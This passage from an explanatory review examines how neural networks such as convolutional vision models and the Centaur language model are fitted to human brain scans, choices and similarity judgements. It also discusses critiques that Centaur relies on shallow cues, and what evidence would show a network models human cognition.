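Storrs and colleagues give some idea of what happens with brain data. They took existing brain scans of 24 people who looked at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places, and compared IT cortex with nine convolutional networks of 8 to 201 layers. To fit each network to the brain data, they reweighted the 100 main directions in each layer and then weighted the layers. They tested the fit on people and pictures left out of the fitting. The table gives the average share of the explainable variation in IT cortex that the networks accounted for.

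| | Without fitting the features | With fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 12% | 21% |
| Trained on ImageNet | 19% | 48% |

Fitting an untrained network helped about as much as training it without fitting. Doing both helped far more than either alone, which suggests that training gives networks useful features in the wrong proportions and fitting corrects the proportions.

Fitting also reduced the differences between networks. Before fitting, eight of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than people's brains differ from one another, but afterwards none did. Of the nine networks, MobileNet matched IT cortex worst when untrained and unfitted, and best when trained and fitted.

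Storrs and colleagues conclude that the nine networks' similarities matter more than their differences. That could be right, since all nine process images through many layers of small local filters. But Avitan and Golan's result makes it hard to rule out that a flexible fit and 62 pictures can't reveal real differences between the networks. To test whether visual experience explains the proportions of features in the brain, Storrs and colleagues suggest comparing networks before any fitting.

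### Centaur

Centaur extends alignment training from judgements about pictures to psychology experiments in general. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and rewrote the data from 160 psychology experiments as text. The experiments included gambling games, memory tests and learning tasks, and the data covered about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices.

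Each text contains the instructions for an experiment, followed by everything one participant saw and did, in order. In one task, participants learn which trees grow best in each of two gardens. The text describes a tree's leaves and branches, then gives the key the participant pressed and the points they won.

The researchers left Llama's own weights unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the new weights to predict the participants' choices and ignored errors on the rest of the text. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor. They held out 10% of the participants and some entire experiments for testing.

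Each model's score is its average loss on people's choices, where lower is better. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists designed for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
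| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% on the person's actual choice, and a loss of 0.56 to 57%. Centaur's lead on the gambling game is less impressive than it looks, because the specialised model's loss was close to the 1.10 that comes from guessing among three options. That model took its settings from a two-option game, and they almost completely failed to transfer.

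Centaur's lead in the familiar experiments also depends partly on how the researchers set up the comparison. Each specialised model used the same settings for all participants, whereas Centaur receives a participant's whole history before predicting the next choice, so it can adjust to that person's habits.

Centaur's uncertainty also accounted for people's response times better than that of Llama or the specialised models. Its internal activity predicted brain scans of 94 people playing a decision game better than Llama's did. For scans of people reading sentences, the correlation improved by only 0.007.

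Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play some of the games itself, with its own earlier choices as input instead of a person's. This is harder, because a model that drifts from human behaviour gets no correction. In a two-option gambling game, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. It also explored uncertain options about as much as people do, which many language models don't.

### Taking the instructions away

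Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur makes these predictions by understanding the tasks. They took the four tasks on which it had matched people best and altered the text in three ways. One version left out the instructions, another kept only the participant's choices, and the third replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.

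A person told to press J every time would do so, but Centaur kept predicting what the original participants had done. It still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced with this misleading order. It beat them on two of the tasks when it was given only the sequence of earlier choices.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat a choice or switch. They add that Centaur does make some use of the context, since it predicted people significantly better with the full text, and that their result doesn't invalidate the general approach. According to Liu and Ding, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* had already found that Centaur still predicted people much better than the specialised models when crucial information was removed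 from the instructions.

People do tend to repeat choices, so a model that uses this tendency deserves a better score than one that doesn't. But this also lets Centaur outscore other models without better explaining what the experiment was designed to study. In the garden task, psychologists want to know how people learn which trees suit which garden, but a model can predict many of the key presses without representing trees or gardens.

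Bowers and others had already found that Centaur does not reproduce basic human limits, such as how many digits people can remember. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) evaluated it as a substitute for human participants and, as their title indicates, judged that it wasn't ready. Live Science asked Centaur's makers to respond to Liu and Ding's findings, but had received no response when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

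### From prediction to theory

Some critics think that predicting human judgements more accurately wouldn't make a network a better model. In The New York Times (2025), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest called prediction "a red herring" because Centaur's makers had not used a theory of cognition to build it. Marcel Binz agreed that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory, "at least not out of the box".

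Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind and towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) adds that Centaur isn't general in the way that people are. A person does different things in a memory test and a gambling game, whereas Centaur continues a story about a participant in both, and only the starting text differs.

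This last argument is weaker than it seems, because at a sufficiently abstract level a brain also does one thing in every experiment, which is to turn signals from the senses into movements. The relevant question is whether Centaur's internal steps differ between a memory test and a gambling game in the ways that people's do. Researchers could investigate this by examining the model's internal activity, which Binz and colleagues propose as future work.

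The best reply to the critics is a case where Centaur helped find a theory that people can understand. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert.

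The researchers turned this into a formal model and compared it with Centaur, using a score that penalises extra adjustable settings, where lower is better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so the choices contained a pattern that the rule missed. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't, and found that in all of them people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. A new rule that blends the two considerations can be stated in one sentence and scored 71.7, as good as Centaur.

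In this example the blended rule is the theory, and Centaur only showed how much was left to explain. An aligned vision network could serve the same purpose for judgements of similarity. It would need to predict those judgements well, but not to work as people do.

### What a model of the average person misses

Most alignment training, including the training behind AligNet, aims to match a group's average judgements, which may not describe any individual. If half of a group always picks the fox as the odd one out from a triplet and the other half always picks the starfish, a model that gives each a probability of 50% matches the group perfectly but describes none of its members.

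Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, measured individual differences that averaging hides. They used data from eight people who had each viewed thousands of photographs in a brain scanner and arranged the same 100 photographs on a screen by similarity.

Arranging 100 pictures took up to 45 minutes, so nobody could do it for thousands. The researchers started from DreamSim, a network that other researchers had trained on many people's similarity judgements. It represents each picture as 1,792 numbers. For each participant, they fitted one weight per number, with a penalty for moving far from the original, and tested the result on pictures left out of the fitting. The correlation with a person's own judgements rose for all eight people, from an average of 0.245 with the general version to 0.314 with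 the personal one.

They then took networks that predict each person's brain scans from pictures and trained them further, so that pictures that are similar according to DreamSim would also produce similar predicted brain activity. One version used the general DreamSim and another the personal one.

To test whether the networks captured individual differences, the researchers checked whether two people who judge pictures alike also have similar networks. With eight people, there are 28 pairs to compare.

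| Network predicting brain scans | Match with the person's own judgements | Match with who resembles whom |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Trained on general judgements | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| Trained on personal judgements | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Training on general judgements brought the networks closer to the people they modelled but did not capture how those people differ. Averaged judgements can improve a model of each person because people have so much in common.

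The brain scans didn't supply the missing information either. People whose scans were alike did not tend to make similar judgements, and the networks fitted to those scans had the same shortcoming. A network can therefore be specific to one person's brain and still fail to capture what is distinctive about how that person relates things to each other.

Personal training reduced the networks' accuracy at predicting brain scans by 9.2% on average, compared with 7.1% for general training, and the loss varied a lot between people. The personally trained networks also no longer reflected which people had similar brain scans. Eight people and 100 pictures are a small basis for conclusions about individual differences. The personally trained networks learned those differences from each person's judgements, so they describe how people vary without explaining why.

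Centaur captures differences between individuals somewhat better than an average would. In one decision game, its simulated players used the same range of strategies as real ones, with some learning by habit, some planning ahead and some mixing the two. But Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain almost no information about the participants themselves, such as age or personality, and are heavily skewed towards people from rich Western countries.

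### Evidence that would count

A network would be a better model in every sense if it predicted people's responses in new controlled experiments, without refitting, after training that a child could have had. Each condition rules out a different way the network could match people's responses for the wrong reason.

Controlled experiments matter because ordinary photographs rarely separate one strategy from another. Avitan and Golan also recommend choosing pictures on which the candidate networks disagree. Their method allows an inexpensive check before anyone recruits participants, which is to run the planned experiment on answers generated by a known network. If the experiment can't identify that network, it won't identify the right one from people's answers either.

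Ruling out refitting prevents a network from matching human judgements only because it was fitted to them. Researchers could still set the temperature to match people's variability, because that doesn't change which picture the network scores highest.

The condition on training is the hardest to meet, and meeting it is what makes a network's success informative about learning. AligNet's students, the harmonised networks and Centaur all fail it because they learned from the judgements or choices of thousands of adults. Lu and colleagues' network was trained on images that simulated an infant's poor eyesight, but it learned from 1.5 million labelled photographs. The Zero-shot World Model learned from one child's video, but nobody has compared its responses with a child's.

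Aligned networks could still help as a control. Suppose researchers trained one network on head-camera video and the accompanying speech, and aligned a second network of the same design with human judgements. If only the aligned network grouped lizards with dogs, the design could evidently represent that grouping, so the first network's failure would come from its child-like training. If the first network grouped them too, researchers could test it at several stages of training, and children at different ages, on the same new triplets, including some in which grouping by colour and grouping by kind give different answers. If the network switched from colour to kind at the same point in its experience as children do, that would be evidence about how children learn to see a lizard as an animal.
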